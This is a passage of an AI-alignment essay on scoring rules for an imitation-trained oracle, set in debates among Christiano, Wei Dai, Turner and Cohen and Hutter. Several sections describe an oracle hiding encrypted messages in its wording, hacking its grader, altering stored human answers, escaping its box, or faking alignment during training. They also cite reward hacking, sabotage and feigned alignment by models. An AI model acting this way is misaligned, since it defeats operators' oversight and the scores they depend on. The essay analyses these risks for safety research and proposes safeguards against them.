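KL(robot ‖ person) = f ln(f/0.05) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/0).

Reverse KL is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, and ln 20, or about 3.0, if it always fails. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) notes that reverse KL generally penalises a model heavily for doing things its target never does. Christiano doesn't specify a direction, but wherever the divergence is finite, failing as often as possible is best in both directions.

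| Score | Always stacks slowly | Fails half the time | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Forward KL (lower is better) | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Reverse KL (lower is better) | ∞ | ∞ | 3.0 |
| Brier score | −1 | −0.45 | −0.90 |
| Same outcome, at any speed | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The robot gets its best Brier score by failing on 52.5% of attempts. This can happen even though the Brier score is strictly proper, because strict properness doesn't determine how the score ranks imperfect matches.

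The last row gives a point whenever the robot and the person get the same outcome, and it is the only one that favours slow stacking. It also rewards the robot for never failing, which would make the robot more reliable than the person. Under a kernel score, the robot would do best by failing sometimes. If s is the similarity between a slow success and a fast one, and successes have no similarity to failures, the failure rate that scores best is 0.525 − 0.475s. That is about 10% when s is 0.9, and 5%, the same as the person's, when s is 1. But somebody has to decide that speed doesn't matter, because no scoring rule can determine that.

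Christiano concludes that the sensible fallback is to maximise either the outcome itself or a rater's score, though he still thinks it is worth trying to fix direct imitation. Nobody is allowed to rate a sealed answer, so an oracle's operators have to build their priorities into the similarity function.

### The same failure in written answers

Suppose the operators give each panel member a week to find out why the bridge closed. Of the members, 95% write several pages of calculations and conclude that corrosion was the cause, and 5% write "I ran out of time". The oracle can't do the calculations, but it has enough evidence to name corrosion in a single sentence.

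If the scorer compares whole texts by exact match, "I ran out of time" scores 0.05 and the correct sentence scores 0. If a judge checks only whether both texts name the same cause, the sentence scores 0.95. However, the problem returns under the strict test that stopped vague answers from winning, which requires each answer to imply the other. The pages of calculations imply the sentence but not vice versa, so the two don't match. The operators can avoid this by having everyone state the cause in a separate one-sentence field and scoring only that field.

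More training may not help an oracle that cannot match people. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, distinguish errors that come from imperfect search or too few examples from errors that occur because the learner can't do what the expert does. Neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove the last kind. One of their examples is a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't reach that point.

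A likelihood score can hide the same weakness in an oracle, because the program feeds the oracle the human text one token at a time. After reading the first two pages of a calculation, the oracle may predict the third page well, even if it could not write the first page itself.

An oracle with too little capacity may also give answers that nobody on the panel would give. Training on the logarithmic score minimises forward KL, which penalises a model for giving low probability to anything people are likely to write. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) warns that a limited model may then spread its probability too widely. Reverse KL pushes a model towards one common answer instead, but operators can't calculate it from a few human answers because they would need to know how likely people are to write each of the oracle's answers.

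Reverse KL might not help much with a divided panel. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that forward and reverse KL become equivalent as the target distribution flattens. In its experiments with large language models, though, reverse KL never made the models' outputs more spread out on average.

Wei Dai lists approximation among the problems that sealing the answers doesn't solve. He asks whether an oracle that can't predict people exactly might end up predicting a human-like agent with non-human values. Greater general ability wouldn't necessarily prevent this. A forum commenter, Eli, discusses the argument that imitating something exactly is harder than surpassing it in skill. For example, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

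A partial remedy is to give the oracle a small fixed reward for declining to answer. If that reward were 0.1, an oracle that could match only the 5% who ran out of time would decline, and a reader would at least know that it had no answer. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops a similar idea for imitators that act over many steps and can stop. Its method degrades gradually when the imitator can't copy the expert exactly.

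### A learned distinguisher as the scorer

Operators could also train a second model to do the scoring, so that they don't have to define similarity themselves. In *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, Taylor compares this approach with the logarithmic score. The second model, called a distinguisher, reads an answer and guesses whether a person or the imitator wrote it. The imitator is rewarded when the distinguisher mistakes its answer for a person's.

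A distinguisher can reveal when an imitation is bad. If people always solve Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the distinguisher can check each grid and identify the imitator. A logarithmic score of −40 is harder to interpret, because it might only mean that people phrase their answers in many ways.

A distinguisher also doesn't need to know the probability of any answer. Some texts are easy to produce but hard to assign a probability to. For example, a computer can easily multiply two large random primes, but calculating the probability of a given product may require factoring it. Taylor notes that nobody has shown that easily imitated behaviour is also easy to model with the logarithmic score.

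But the imitator can differ from people in ways the distinguisher doesn't notice. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that a distinguisher that understands grammar but not content would train a system only to write grammatical answers. Even a very capable distinguisher may miss a message hidden in small details, because encryption can make the message look random to anyone without the key. An oracle could hide such a message in its choice of words, and people or other AI systems would receive it in the unscored episodes.

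Taylor says the logarithmic score doesn't have this problem. If people use 1,000 wordings equally often and the oracle gives half its probability to one wording that carries a message, the oracle loses about 0.69 points on average. A distinguisher that processes one answer at a time would receive only an ordinary sentence.

A distinguisher doesn't solve the block-stacking problem either. If it sees one attempt by the person and one by the robot, it can always tell them apart unless both fail, in which case it guesses. Its success rate is 1 − 0.025f, where f is the robot's failure rate, so it is lowest, at 97.5%, when the robot always fails. If it sees only one attempt at a time, its success rate is the same for any robot failure rate from 5% to 100%, so the robot gains nothing by stacking the blocks.

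Christiano describes another version of the problem in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. In a video game, the person sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. The distinguisher learns that whoever collects a star is human. The AI then tries to get stars and earns very few points, although it could have matched the person's score by other means.

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes solving this by having the person change how they do the task so that the AI can copy them. The person also gets feedback from the distinguisher and tries to be mistaken for the AI. In the video game, the person would stop collecting stars. With the blocks, the person would slow down to 10 seconds, which the robot could match, so the distinguisher would be right only half the time.

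The method also works when the AI commits to an action and the person chooses one without seeing it. The distinguisher then guesses which action is whose. But the person and the AI must be able to do the task in a way that looks the same. If the person can only walk and the AI can only crawl, the method can't teach the AI to move, even though both can move.

For an oracle, this feedback has a drawback. The distinguisher was trained on the oracle's earlier answers, so a person who studies it also learns something about those answers. Over time, the panel might start to write like the oracle, and agreement between them would mean less. A fixed answer format provides some of the same benefit without giving the panel information about the oracle's answers.

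### How dangerous a poor imitation could be

Most of the failures above would waste the oracle's abilities without endangering anyone. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept extinction if they had that control. An AI that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be imitating people extremely poorly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

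The argument doesn't require a perfect imitation, since even the robot that always fails does nothing resembling a takeover. But the argument concerns only extinction, so an oracle that meets its conditions could still mislead readers. The argument is also weaker for a system with powers no person has had, because the training data can't show what people would do with them.

The training method matters too. Cohen and Hutter's case is about supervised learning, which they contrast with reinforcement learning, where a system chooses actions to maximise a reward. Training an oracle with a reward for exact match is reinforcement learning, even though the reward measures imitation. Developers often try to restrain such systems by keeping them close, in KL divergence, to a model that only predicts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this doesn't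 reliably work when the predictive model is an imitation of a trusted policy.

Letting the imitator ask for help allows a firmer guarantee. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, its probability can be bounded when the imitator acts instead. The imitator also asks for help less and less often. But the person would never stack slowly either, so this kind of guarantee treats harmless departures from the person's behavior the same way as dangerous ones.

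### The dispute over a physical scorer

In 2019, two commenters on alignment, Wei Dai and Alex Turner, disagreed about whether an oracle could tamper with its scorer. Dai had argued that reward hacking can't happen if only an automated system sees the oracle's answer and it just computes a simple distance from an independent human answer. Turner objected that the score comes from a physical system that the oracle's output can affect. He thought making the grader hard to hack was the same problem as making the box hard to escape, because the operators are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

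Wei Dai asked whether the precautions would at least make the risk much smaller. Christiano answered a different way, saying that gradient descent wouldn't optimise for hacking the grader. Gradient descent is the usual method of training neural networks, which adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction reduces its loss. If θ stands for the parameters, o for the oracle's answer and d(o, H) for its distance from the human answer H, the adjustment depends on

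∂d/∂θ = (∂d/∂o) × (∂o/∂θ).

The software holds H and the formula for d fixed when it calculates this. The calculation has no term for any effect of the oracle's output on the human answer or the program, so it never points towards tampering.

This reply works best for scores that software can differentiate directly, such as the logarithmic score. Operators who use exact match or a model judge generally need reinforcement learning, which makes an answer more likely when its recorded reward is above average. If the oracle happened to give an answer that corrupted the scoring program and made it record a perfect score, training would reinforce that answer. Simple code and a secure machine make this less likely.

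Christiano conceded that an oracle that hacked its way to zero loss would stop receiving updates, so the behaviour could persist. But he pointed out that the same is true of any other way of tampering with training. He thought the problem belonged under *inner alignment*, the question of whether a trained system pursues the goal its training was meant to give it.

Wei Dai then revised his position twice. He first distinguished a system that minimises the actual distance between its answer and the human answer from one that minimises the number the grader computes. Only the latter would hack the grader, but the two behave identically in every training episode without hacking, so the operators can't distinguish them by their scores. He then realised that a system minimising the actual distance might break out of its box and change the human answer. The operators want a system that minimises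 the actual distance while ignoring its influence on the human answer. Wei Dai thought this was a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

Cohen and Hutter give a reason to think it may be less unnatural than it sounds. Suppose a goal-directed part develops inside a predictor. In its experience, its choices have affected only the computation that produces the prediction. A world model in which those choices affect nothing else fits that experience and is simpler than one in which they also affect the outside world, so this part has no reason to look for a way to influence the outside world.

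That argument seems strongest for an oracle that has only made predictions. If developers have also trained the model to run programs and edit files, its training has included outputs that changed things outside it.

Cohen and Hutter also respond to the worry that a hidden part with its own goals would imitate people during training to avoid being changed, then act on those goals later. During training, its only useful job would be approving the output of whatever part does the imitating. They argue that this job takes no intelligence, so training should tend to replace the hidden part with something simpler, though they admit the argument isn't conclusive.

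Some training methods select for tampering more directly. A commenter named Ofer imagined an algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters whenever the model fails and otherwise leaves them alone. After enough episodes, the surviving model would probably be one whose behaviour also makes later episodes succeed. Ofer later agreed that gradient descent doesn't work this way, but thought evolutionary methods might. Operators who train many oracles and keep the one with the best long-term record would apply a mild form of the same selection.

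### What a scoring rule can change

Suppose the oracle would naturally write "corrosion" and the person would write "flood damage". The oracle could get a perfect score in three ways, depending on what it minimises:

| What the oracle minimises | How it gets a perfect score | What the scoring rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the answer the person would give without interference | Write "flood damage" | Determine which answer is best |
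| The number the program records | Alter the program or its memory | Leave fewer openings, if the rule is simple |
| Distance from the answer on file | Get the person to write "corrosion", or replace the stored answer | Nothing directly |

A strictly proper score can't protect the scoring program from tampering, because an oracle that controls the recorded score can set it to the maximum under any rule. It also can't protect the human answer from the oracle's influence, because the proofs that honest reporting maximizes the expected score assume that the oracle's report doesn't affect that answer.

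The scoring rule and the question do affect how much the oracle would gain by tampering. Under exact match, the best honest answer about the bridge earns 0.35. If a failed attempt earns zero, tampering is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 35%. On a question where 95% of people agree, the chance would have to be above 95%. But if the oracle keeps its honest score when tampering fails, any chance of success makes tampering worthwhile.

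Each kind of tampering needs its own safeguard. A second machine can recompute the score from the stored answers, which would expose a corrupted number without anyone reading the oracle's text. The panel can keep a separate copy of its answers where the oracle's machine can't reach it, which would expose a replaced answer. Neither check would catch the oracle influencing what people write, for example through answers of its own that they read in earlier episodes, so operators also need to control what the panel sees.

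Wei Dai suggests that if the oracle predicts that a hostile government or another AI will take control of its reward, it might give answers that benefit that government or AI. Collecting and scoring the human answer soon after the question would leave less time for such a takeover.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, who used causal diagrams to show when an agent gains by changing its reward process. In their analysis, the agent has no incentive to tamper if it judges future plans by its current reward function, or if the designers base its reward on a counterfactual situation that its actions can't affect. Hiding the oracle's answers is meant to meet the second condition. Turner objects that the real machine may contain a path of influence that the diagram leaves out.

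Recent surveys show that models readily exploit the scores they train on. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that cheat on known test cases and write obscure code to hide errors. These models game the score without altering the scorer. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models which learn to exploit rewards may go on to behave worse, including by committing sabotage and pretending to share their developers' goals.

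The choice of scoring rule could therefore affect tampering indirectly, because an oracle that has learned to exploit an easily gamed score may be more likely to interfere with the scorer if it gets access. Operators who catch an oracle gaming its score should fix the flaw it found and also check what the oracle can reach on the scoring machine.
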